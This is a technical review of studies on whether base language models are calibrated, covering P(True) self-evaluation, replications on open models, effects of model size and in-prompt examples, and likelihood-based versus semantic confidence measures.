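Someone who asks a model an open question gets a single answer and wants to know whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues first approached this problem by making "none of the above" the last option in multiple-choice questions, so that a model had to decide whether any of the other options was right instead of only ranking them. This made calibration worse and sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

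They had more success with a prompt that proposes a single answer:

```
Question: [the question]
Proposed Answer: [one answer]
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The probability of "(A)" is the model's P(True). To test its calibration, Kadavath and colleagues turned each BIG-bench question into two, one proposing the correct answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong option. The largest model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Answers with a P(True) close to 100% were wrong, and answers with a P(True) close to 0% were right, more often than those probabilities implied.

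Because of the pairing, exactly half of the proposed answers are true, so a model that always gave 50% would be calibrated. This model's probabilities covered a wide range, so its calibration did not come from doing that. Accuracy in this format also rose with model size, so the larger models were distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Why one answer is harder to judge than a list

If a question about the capital of Australia offers Canberra and Sydney as options, a model only needs to rate Canberra as more plausible. If the prompt proposes Sydney alone, the model has to recall that there is a better answer. It also has to produce an absolute probability, not just a ranking. Renormalising over lettered options makes their probabilities add up to 100%, but they may not when the model judges each option separately.

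Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured P(True) on MMLU for their six open base models. They asked about each of the four options separately, with all four visible in the prompt. One option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option a P(True) of 25% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875.

| Base model | ECE of P(True) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 |
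| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE, but its Brier score is no better than the 0.1875 a model would get by always predicting 25%. Llama 3.1 8B's Brier score is slightly worse than 0.1875. Only Llama 3.1 70B has both a low ECE and a Brier score far below 0.1875, so it is the only one of the six that clearly reproduces the good result for Anthropic's largest model.

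Judging whether an answer is correct was much harder for Gemma 3 27B than choosing a letter. It picked the correct letter on 73% of the questions. If it had given its pick a 73% probability of being correct and each of the other options 9%, its Brier score over all the options would have been about 0.11. Its actual score was worse, at 0.18, even though the prompt included the alternatives. Its true-or-false answers hardly reflect the information it uses to choose a letter.

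### Judging the model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues then applied the true-or-false prompt to answers that the models had written themselves. They sampled an answer at a temperature of 1, inserted it as the proposed answer, and read off P(True). They used five main tasks:

- TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions with short answers
- Lambada, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage
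- arithmetic, from one-digit sums to three-digit multiplication
- GSM8k, a set of mathematical word problems, for which the model writes out its reasoning
- HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python programs

In the zero-shot tests, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, almost every answer from the largest model had a P(True) above 50%, whether right or wrong. Right answers still tended to have higher values than wrong ones, so the model could distinguish between them to some extent.

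"Zero-shot" is a slightly misleading name for these tests, because the prompt still began with six worked judgments, three true and three false, which Kadavath and colleagues had written by hand and used for every task. In the 20-shot tests, the examples came from the same task as the question. Calibration was much better in those tests, and they describe it as reasonable. The extra examples improved discrimination, as measured by AUROC, much less.

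A likely reason examples from the task improve calibration is that they show the model how often the proposed answers are right. Suppose an answer has features that are four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If half of all proposed answers are right, the odds that this one is right are 4 to 1, or 80%. If only a tenth are right, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. Without examples, a base model can't tell whether the proposed answers come from a textbook or from a weak student. Learning the share of right answers would shift all its probabilities in the same direction without changing their order, so calibration would improve while AUROC stayed the same.

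This problem doesn't arise with the paired questions, because an even split between true and false is a natural default. A model's own answers may be right 5% or 90% of the time, so the good calibration on the paired questions doesn't carry over to them.

### Showing the model several of its answers

To give the model more to compare, Kadavath and colleagues also sampled five answers to the same question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked whether a particular one was correct. In their example, the ideas for the third president of the United States include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and they ask the model whether Monroe is correct.

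The list of sampled answers improved self-evaluation considerably on TriviaQA, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on GSM8k and HumanEval. Short answers often recur word for word, so the list shows how often the model gives each one. If four of five samples agree, the fifth is probably wrong. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the model would have to work out what each one does to detect agreement. The improvement on short answers may therefore come partly from counting repetitions, which an evaluator could do without asking the model anything.

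The appendix compares three methods by Brier score: the fixed prompt alone, the fixed prompt with five sampled answers, and 20 examples with five sampled answers. The third method had the lowest score on every task. However, a low Brier score is weak evidence of good judgment on tasks that a model almost always fails. For example, a model that solves 2% of programming problems and gives every solution a P(True) of 0% has a Brier score of 0.02, while always answering 50% would give 0.25. For this reason, scores on arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval did not improve steadily with model size.

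Another comparison in the appendix is easier to relate to practical use. Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 50%, which were substantially more accurate than the full set. The difference grew with model size. By this measure, the fixed prompt seemed to work better than 20 examples on GSM8k and HumanEval, perhaps because answers to these benchmarks are long.

Kadavath and colleagues take the growing difference as a sign that larger models improve more at checking answers than at producing them. But the difference can grow even if checking doesn't improve. Suppose a model always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of its answers are right, 17% of those it accepts are right, a gain of 12 percentage points. If 30% of its answers are right, the figure is 63%, a gain of 33 points. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers in this way,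 and it also rose with the size of the judging model. Larger models therefore probably did become better judges, but this doesn't show that judging improved faster than answering.

### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

The wrong options in the paired questions were chosen at random, and many were probably easy to rule out. A model's own wrong answers tend to be harder for it to rule out, because it is more likely to produce answers to which it assigns a high probability. Suppose a model gives James Monroe a 30% probability of being the third president and Michael Jackson 0.1%. Random selection would pick these two wrong answers equally often, but the model would produce Monroe 300 times as often as Jackson. Sampling therefore favours the errors that the model is least able to recognise. Kadavath and colleagues also suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own answers.

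In one experiment, models of different sizes judged one another's answers. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge. Even when the smallest model was the judge, its own answers were easier to classify than the largest model's. The difficulty of judging an answer therefore seems to depend at least partly on how capable the model that wrote it is, and not only on whether that model is also the judge.

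More recent work supports this explanation. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models make more superficial errors, such as self-contradictions, that other models easily detect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult mathematical problems. All three found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Both Gemini and GPT-5 missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's result doesn't show that models are especially bad at finding their own errors.

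*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two effects. Six models judged the same wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. The size of this effect in text-only base models is unknown.

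A plausible cause is that the gap in knowledge that led to a base model's error also prevents the model from detecting it. The cause can't be that the model recognises the answer as its own, because nothing in the prompt identifies the author. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that marking an answer as the model's own does raise its confidence in the chat format of post-trained models.

### Tests on open base models

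Replications on open base models have mostly had worse results. The closest is *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. Its prompts included sampled answers and 10 solved examples instead of 20. P(True) separated right from wrong answers far less well than semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of a model's sampled answers vary. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

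The paper did not test calibration, on the grounds that nobody can add up the probabilities of every wording of an answer. This objection doesn't apply to P(True), which is already the model's probability that the answer is correct, so the paper leaves open whether P(True) was calibrated.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) also found that OPT was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on CoQA. On the paper's measure, P(True) scored 68.4, slightly below the 70.4 for a random ranking of the answers. A perfect ranking would score 93.7.

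*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested the prompt by Kadavath and colleagues on ten datasets, without including example judgments. The average AUROC of P(True) was 0.55 for the base version of Mistral 7B and 0.54 for Llama 3 8B; random guessing would give 0.5. The paper also tested a simpler signal, the lowest probability the model gave any token in the essential part of its answer.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, P(True) | Mistral 7B, lowest token probability | Llama 3 8B, P(True) | Llama 3 8B, lowest token probability |
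|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Film casts | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Winogrande | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On the first four datasets, the probabilities these models assigned to their answers as they wrote them predicted correctness much better than their later judgments did. Neither signal worked on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. These figures measure discrimination, not calibration.

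*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) found poor calibration in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. The models answered MMLU questions without the multiple-choice options, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" after each answer. More accurate models did not have better ECE, and their AUROC was only slightly better. The paper's graphs combine base and post-trained models, so they don't show how much of the error comes from the base models.

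Kapoor and colleagues give separate figures for 62 easy programming problems, after adjusting the temperature using data from other tasks. The base version of Mistral 7B solved 27% of the problems and had an ECE of 0.70. If it was overconfident throughout, its average P(True) was about 98%, so it rated nearly all its programs as very likely correct. Llama 2 7B had an ECE of 0.41, but it solved only two problems, which is too few to say much about how well it recognises correct programs.

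Results can also differ between models on the same questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared P(True) with the average likelihood of an answer's tokens on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. P(True) was better calibrated for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08 compared with 0.13. It was worse for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which may be post-trained, with an ECE of 0.28 compared with 0.12.

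These results contradict any general claim that base models know when their answers are right, but they don't refute the main finding by Kadavath and colleagues, because none of the replications combined a similarly sized model with 20 examples from the task and a measurement of calibration. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and included no example judgments in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues also found poor calibration without examples from the task. An open base model with about 70 billion parameters would allow a fairer test, especially since Llama 3.1 70B did well on MMLU answer options.

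### What training can bring out

A model may contain information about whether its answers are right even if its P(True) doesn't reflect it. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models on graded answers to questions that were not about programming. On the programming problems, Mistral 7B's AUROC then rose from 0.66 to 0.85 and its ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21. Llama 2 7B's AUROC also rose, but its ECE got slightly worse, so better discrimination did not guarantee better calibration on a new task.

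Far less training may be enough. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give their open-ended answers. The paper found that the base models could largely do this already, and that training on 160 examples made their predictions better calibrated on three benchmarks. The experiment tested agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than correctness, and it used only one training run per condition.

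Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. After training on TriviaQA, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks it was poorly calibrated and usually too low, and its AUROC on Lambada was only 0.61. P(IK) comes from an extra output added to the network, and the training also changed the rest of the network, so these results are not evidence about the token probabilities of an unmodified base model.

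## Does calibration improve with model size, more training and examples in the prompt?

Larger base models are usually better calibrated than smaller ones on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but size makes no clear difference on short free-form answers. More training also seems to help, although the evidence on question answering comes from a single small model. Solved examples in the prompt improve calibration in some tests and worsen it in others, and calibration can be worse with one example than with none.

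### Larger models on lettered questions

The best-known evidence that calibration improves with model size comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who compared their four base models on BIG-bench. ECE fell with size on the multiple-choice questions and their true-or-false versions. The root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, followed much the same trend. All four models were trained on the same number of tokens, so size is the only obvious difference between them. Kadavath and colleagues also cite the BIG-bench paper (Srivastava et al., 2022) for the same conclusion about a wider range of models.

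Kadavath and colleagues left out models with fewer than 800 million parameters because these did poorly on many of the tests. Zhu and colleagues included much smaller ones when they tested the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MMLU questions with five solved examples in the prompt. Every model did only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell with each increase in size.

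For a model that is right about 25% of the time, ECE is roughly its average confidence minus 25%. The larger models therefore had a lower ECE because they were less confident, and the distributions of confidence that Zhu and colleagues plot confirm this. They suggest that larger models are more aware of their own limits. A simpler possibility is that small models favour certain letters. Suppose a model gives 70% to A and 10% to each of the other letters, whatever the question. Its ECE is about 0.45, and its log loss on the answer is

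−0.25 ln 0.7 − 0.75 ln 0.1 = 1.82 nats.

A model with no knowledge of the subject could reduce its ECE to zero and its loss to 1.39 nats by giving each answer letter a probability of 25%. A model can therefore become much better calibrated on MMLU before it can answer the questions.

The trend is less regular in other models. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration improved steadily with size in OPT, LLaMA-2 and FLAN-T5 (which is post-trained), but LLaMA had outliers, and they conclude that factors other than size may matter. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA base models on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative. The 30-billion-parameter model was more accurate but worse calibrated than the 7-billion-parameter model with one, two, four or eight examples in the prompt. With eight, the larger model had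 an accuracy of 96.4% and an ECE of 0.080, compared with 95.4% and 0.064 for the smaller one. Cao and colleagues found that entropy drifts almost as much in large models as in small ones over long prose.

### Longer training

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so researchers can measure calibration at different stages. Zhu and colleagues used copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from steps 256 and 512, then steps 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling each time, and the last step, 143,000.

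Training affected calibration more on the first tokens of entity names in Wikipedia text than on ordinary next tokens from the Pile. Before step 1,000, the model's accuracy on entity names was close to zero, even when it assigned a high probability to its prediction.

On MMLU, accuracy barely rose during training, but ECE fell until the last checkpoint, when it increased. Zhu and colleagues offer overfitting only as a hypothesis. But overfitting should also have raised ECE on the Pile's test text, and ECE there stayed low to the end. A small change in the model's preference for certain answer letters is at least as likely, because when accuracy is at chance, any extra confidence in a letter raises ECE.

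This is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers one model that could not do the task, and only two of the copies come from the second half of training. Liu and colleagues found that Full-ECE fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, but they measured it on next tokens in ordinary text. Tracking calibration on questions that a model gradually learns to answer would be more informative.

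### Examples in the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on BIG-bench was better with five examples in the prompt than with none. GPT-3's calibration on MMLU had also improved with examples.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of examples in smaller steps and found a less favourable pattern. They drew examples at random from the training set for each test question and averaged each result over ten runs. Besides SST-2, they used AGNews (sorting news into four topics), RTE (deciding whether one text implies another) and CB (a similar task with three possible answers). The table gives the ECE for two base models.

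| Dataset | Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LLaMA-30B | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| SST-2 | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.043 | 0.223 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| CB | LLaMA-30B | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| CB | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.125 | 0.316 | 0.177 | 0.221 | 0.210 |
| RTE | LLaMA-30B | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| RTE | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
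| AGNews | LLaMA-30B | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| AGNews | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.123 |

With eight examples in the prompt, calibration error is lower than with none in only two of the eight rows, and in one of those the difference is 0.003. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration tends to get worse with the first few examples and then improve, which describes SST-2 well. On CB, the error also peaks at one example, but it then stays far above its starting value. The error changes little on RTE, and on AGNews the first example lowers it for both models.

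The results therefore conflict with those of Kadavath and colleagues, even when the numbers of examples are similar. With four examples, close to the five they used, calibration is worse than with none in six of the eight rows.

### Why one example can raise the error

On SST-2, the first example raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 61% to 93%. At 93% accuracy, even 100% confidence in every answer would be only 7 points too high, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163. The rest must be underconfidence. The example raised the model's accuracy more than its confidence.

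The model's probabilities may well have become more useful at the same time. A model that gives 61% to each of its answers and is right 61% of the time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that gives 77% to each answer and is right 93% of the time has a worse ECE, 0.16, but a better Brier score, 0.09.

A preference for one label could produce this underconfidence. A single example shows only one of the two labels, and the model may tend to repeat it. Suppose the example is positive and the model then classifies a negative review. Without the preference, the model would give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "negative", or a probability of 90%. If the preference multiplies the odds of "positive" by 6, the odds become 9 to 6, and the probability of "negative" falls to 60%. The model still answers correctly, but with far too little confidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test this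 explanation, although it fits the results of their attempts to correct the probabilities afterwards.

They first fitted a temperature to LLaMA-2-7B's predictions with one example in the prompt, which lowered the ECE on SST-2 only from 0.223 to 0.197. A temperature treats both labels alike, so it cannot remove a preference for one of them. They then reduced the ECE to 0.007 with "scaling-binning", which fits a correction, sorts the corrected values into bins and replaces each one with its bin's average.

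According to the argument from local loss optimality, base training should already have made easy improvements like the second correction. The correction still helped, so the argument's conditions did not hold for these prompts, probably because texts with one labeled film review followed by another are rare in the training data. With eight examples, the prompt gives the model more evidence about the labels.

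Another experiment suggests that the content of the examples matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B prompts containing eight different labeled reviews, one labeled review repeated eight times, or one review repeated with a single label at the end.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different labeled reviews | 95.4% | 0.064 |
| One labeled review, repeated | 82.0% | 0.111 |
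| One review repeated, with one label | 60.7% | 0.219 |

### Why the two studies of examples disagree

Kadavath and colleagues' prompts list the possible answers, so the model can tell what kind of answer to give even without examples. Without such a list, the first example also has to show the model what the task is. When Zhang and colleagues added one example on AGNews, the entropy of LLaMA-30B's next-token distribution fell from 3.92 to 0.65. If these values are in nats, the drop is equivalent to going from about 50 equally likely tokens to about two. Further examples changed the entropy much less.

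Some of the low calibration errors without examples come from models that were barely doing the task. Without examples, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on SST-2 was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses with a confidence near 50% is well calibrated. When an example gets the model to do the task rather than guess, its calibration error can also be larger.

How confidence is calculated may also matter. On CB, Zhang and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.193 and an accuracy of 0.500 for LLaMA-30B without examples in the prompt. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between these, which is 0.307, but the published ECE is 0.069. The average confidence and the ECE must therefore come from different probabilities. The average confidence probably uses raw probabilities, because the most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least a third after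 renormalising. The ECE probably uses renormalised probabilities.

With one example, the average confidence on CB was 0.566 and the accuracy was 0.696, so the difference shrank to 0.130, but the published ECE more than quadrupled. Whether the first example improved calibration on CB may therefore depend on whether one renormalises.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four sets of reasoning questions, and on three of them ECE rose sharply with the first example. On CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-30B's ECE went from 0.048 without examples to 0.232 with one and 0.289 with eight. The examples in these prompts contain written explanations, which the model imitates before it answers, so the increase may come from the model's written reasoning rather than from simply having examples in the prompt.

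### No trend with size on free-form answers

Nakkiran and colleagues reached a different conclusion about size. They tested 28 base models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of math problems. Every prompt included five solved examples. The models answered in their own words, either briefly or in a full sentence, and the researchers calculated their semantic confidence from 50 sampled answers to each question.

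Nearly all the models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their theory does not predict that calibration depends on size, and that the improvements with size reported earlier were on multiple-choice questions.

| | Kadavath and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
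|---|---|---|
| Base models | 4, all from Anthropic | 28, from several families |
| Parameters | 0.8 to 52 billion | 0.5 to 72 billion |
| Answer | A letter | A word, number or sentence |
| Confidence | Probability of the letter | Share of 50 samples |
| Examples | 0 or 5 | 5 |
| Error compared with | Number of parameters | Accuracy |
| Result | Error falls with size | No correlation |

The number of examples probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size in almost all of their tests. The other differences could all contribute.

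### Do small models fail at the format?

To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is best and then connect that option to its label, a step that free-form answers don't require. A small model may fail at this second step even if its uncertainty about the options is reasonable. It would then choose letters for reasons unrelated to the question, and its confidence in them would have little to do with accuracy.

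The Pythia results fit this explanation, since the small models were confident in letters that were correct about as often as random guesses. They don't prove it, because a model that understood the format but knew none of the answers would also score 25%. The true-or-false results of Kadavath and colleagues don't settle the question either, because the model still had to answer with a letter, "(A)" for true and "(B)" for false.

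Results on newer models give this explanation some further support. If calibration improves with size because larger models have mastered the multiple-choice format, the trend should weaken once even small models can use answer letters. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, even the small models did much better than chance on MMLU, and the larger model in each family had a similar calibration error or, in Gemma's case, a higher one. But the sample was small, so the tests could have missed a modest trend.

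Small models can also be poorly calibrated on free-form answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found one clear exception to their general result, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which was poorly calibrated when it answered grade-school math problems in full sentences. They also trained a small add-on to predict the model's final answers from the question alone, and its predictions were poor. The same model did better with brief answers. This suggests that small models can lose calibration on any format that is hard for them, not just when they answer with letters.

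### Does accuracy hide an effect of size?

Nakkiran and colleagues compared calibration error with accuracy because developers often don't publish how they trained their models. Accuracy reflects the amount and quality of the training text as well as the number of parameters. A recent model with 4 billion parameters may be more accurate than an older one with 7 billion, so pooling several families could hide a modest improvement in calibration with size within each family.

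Using accuracy as a stand-in for model size may have hidden a weak trend in calibration, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one, since the Qwen2.5 models alone range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It also doesn't explain why the smallest models in the study were already so well calibrated that they had little room for improvement.

Kadavath and colleagues also found no correlation between accuracy and calibration, but they compared different tasks for the same model. That result is not evidence about whether a larger model is better calibrated than a smaller one on the same task.

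### Do the measures treat ignorance differently?

The two measures can give very different calibration errors for a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question. On a lettered question, the model has to divide its probability among four options, so a bias toward one letter becomes high confidence. If it gives 80% to A every time and is right 25% of the time, its error is 55 points. On a free-form question, the model may produce many different answers. If the most common one makes up 6% of the samples and is right 1% of the time, the error is only 5 points.

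When a model has low accuracy on free-form questions, its confidence is therefore often low too, which keeps the calibration error small even if its confidence doesn't closely track which questions it answers correctly. This isn't guaranteed, since a model could give the same wrong answer almost every time. But it gives small models an advantage on hard free-form questions that they don't have on lettered ones.

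Newer base models are also often trained on several times as much text as those of Kadavath and colleagues, including material meant to improve question answering, as in Olmo 3. A small model from 2025 may have seen far more questions followed by answers than one from 2022. This could have removed a trend that was real in the older models.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

A decisive test would ask the same questions in open and multiple-choice form, using a single family of base models that differ only in size. Pythia meets this condition but can't answer most MMLU questions correctly, so it would need easier ones. Qwen2.5 covers a wider range of ability. Trivia questions would work for either family, because an evaluator can ask them openly or add three wrong options. Both versions should use several thousand questions, the same number of solved examples in the prompt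 and the same calibration measure.

The lettered version would also need a check on whether the model can use letters at all. One option is to ask every question four times, so that each answer appears once beside each letter, and average the probabilities by answer. A model that always gives 70% to A and 10% to every other letter would then give each answer

(0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.25,

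which is calibrated for a model that cannot tell the answers apart. A second check is to state the correct answer in the prompt and see whether the model picks its letter.

If the format explains the trend, the error of small models should fall sharply after averaging, and calibration should improve little more with size among models that pass the second check. If larger models are still better calibrated after both checks, but only on the lettered questions, the difference between the measures is the more likely explanation. If calibration also improves with size on the free-form questions, that would mean that comparing calibration with accuracy across families had hidden a real effect.

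## Can the probability of a short free-form answer serve as confidence in it?

The probability of an answer's exact words is a poor measure of confidence because it depends on the answer's length and on how many other ways the answer could be worded. The total probability of all wordings with the same meaning is a much better measure. By that measure, most base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, but they are underconfident on math problems when they reason in writing first.

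### Length and wording

An answer's sequence likelihood, the product of its token probabilities, shrinks as the answer gets longer. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a likelihood of only 0.66. Many researchers therefore use the length-normalised likelihood, the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which is 0.9 in this example.

A separate problem is that the same answer can be worded in several ways, which splits its probability among several strings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.15 and "The capital is Paris" 0.10. The model's probability for Paris as the answer is 0.75, but no single string has more than 0.50.

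Normalising for length does not solve this problem. If the three strings have one, three and four tokens, their scores are:

| Answer | Tokens | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It's Paris | 3 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| The capital is Paris | 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The normalised scores add up to 1.59, so they can't be the probabilities of three different outcomes. The least likely string also has the highest score.

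Normalising by length can also hide a model's doubt. Suppose the model is only 30% sure which composer wrote a piece, and the composer's name has four tokens. The first token gets a probability of 0.30, and the other three get nearly 1 because they only complete the name. The sequence likelihood is 0.30, which is the right confidence, but the normalised score is 0.30^(1/4) = 0.74.

Normalising seems to make a modest difference to how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *When to Read Documents or QA History* (2023) calls it essential, but reports only a slight improvement in choosing which questions a model should answer. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) compared the raw and normalised likelihoods on models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families, which may be post-trained. With Llama 2, normalising lowered the result on TriviaQA from 88.2 to 87.8 (higher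 is better) and raised it on CoQA from 69.5 to 72.7.

### Calibration of the normalised likelihood

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of the normalised likelihood with OpenAI's code-davinci-002. They don't say whether it is a base model, but it probably is, because OpenAI gave its instruction-following models of that period other names, such as text-davinci-002. The model answered questions from memory after seeing solved examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

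The three datasets were Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining at least two facts. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the model's overall accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.8% | 0.038 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
| Natural Questions | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
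| HotpotQA | 29.8% | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.209 |

Calibration was good on TriviaQA but poor on the harder sets, mostly because of overconfidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 59% on Natural Questions and 55% on HotpotQA, so confidence fell much less than accuracy as the questions got harder. The example with the composer's name suggests one reason, which is that a model that doesn't know the answer can still be sure how to finish a name it has started. Exact matching may also have added to the measured overconfidence by counting some correct answers as wrong. It is less strict on TriviaQA, which accepts several spellings of an answer.

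On HotpotQA, the model's scores predicted whether its answers were correct worse than a constant forecast of 29.8%, but they ranked the answers well. The most confident tenth of answers were right 68% of the time, compared with 83% on Natural Questions and 95% on TriviaQA. Someone who only wants to pick out the most reliable answers could use these scores, but shouldn't read them as probabilities.

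Adding solved examples to the prompt made the model more accurate on Natural Questions but did not steadily improve its calibration. The ECE was 0.117 with two examples, 0.244 with eight and 0.134 with 64. The source of the examples mattered little. When Si and colleagues tested the model on TriviaQA with examples from Natural Questions, the ECE was 0.016, slightly lower than with TriviaQA's own examples.

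### The prompt changes the score

The likelihood of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect in five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on four datasets, including TriviaQA. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the prompt. All their main scores are length-normalised.

The main tests used post-trained models. The prompt that produced the answers asked for a short guess and a stated probability. The answers' average score was 0.73 after this full prompt and 0.15 after the bare question. The average score was above accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset with the full prompt, but below accuracy in 18 of them with the bare question. Most of the models therefore looked overconfident or underconfident depending on which prompt was used to score the same answers.

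Much of the change probably comes from the model splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer. An assistant that sees only a question tends to reply in a sentence, so a bare "Paris" gets little probability. In one of Kim and Kang's comparisons, telling the model to give only a short guess raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.56. An answer also tends to get a higher probability under the prompt that produced it, because the model wrote it by choosing the most likely token at each step.

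Kim and Kang repeated the test on the base versions. Changing the prompt changed the ECE of the token score by 0.14 on average, about half as much as in the post-trained models. This result is less reliable because they had to discard answers that did not follow the requested format, which was common with base models. They kept 97% of the questions for Qwen3.5-9B but only 12% for Ministral-3-8B. Including solved examples in the prompt, as Si and colleagues did, should reduce this problem by showing a base model the expected format.

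### Counting meanings instead of strings

Semantic confidence, the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning, avoids the length and wording problems. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate it from 50 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1, and grade the most common answer.

The grouping method depends on the task. For math problems with a short answer or a chain of thought, a program extracts the final answer and standardises its notation. When answers are full sentences, another language model, Qwen3-14B, reduces each one to its core answer. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B also checks whether two answers are equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" end up in the same group.

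The shares estimate the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. At a temperature of 0.7, the model produces the first 82% of the time, so that answer's share overstates the model's confidence.

The estimate is also less precise with fewer samples. If the true share is 0.70, an estimate from 50 samples typically differs from it by about 0.06, and one from 10 samples by about 0.14. Small samples also make a model look too confident on questions it knows nothing about. If it gives a different answer every time, the largest group still has a share of 0.10 with 10 samples, compared with 0.02 with 50.

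Si and colleagues also tried this kind of measure, with 10 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and without grouping them by meaning. The ECE was lower than with the normalised likelihood on Natural Questions (0.143) and HotpotQA (0.207), but higher on TriviaQA (0.119). The low temperature and small sample both push confidence up, so they may explain some of the error.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a lower calibration error for a newer open model, Olmo 3 7B, which may be the base version. With agreement among sampled answers as the confidence measure, the model had an ECE of 0.069 on TriviaQA and an AUROC of 0.88.

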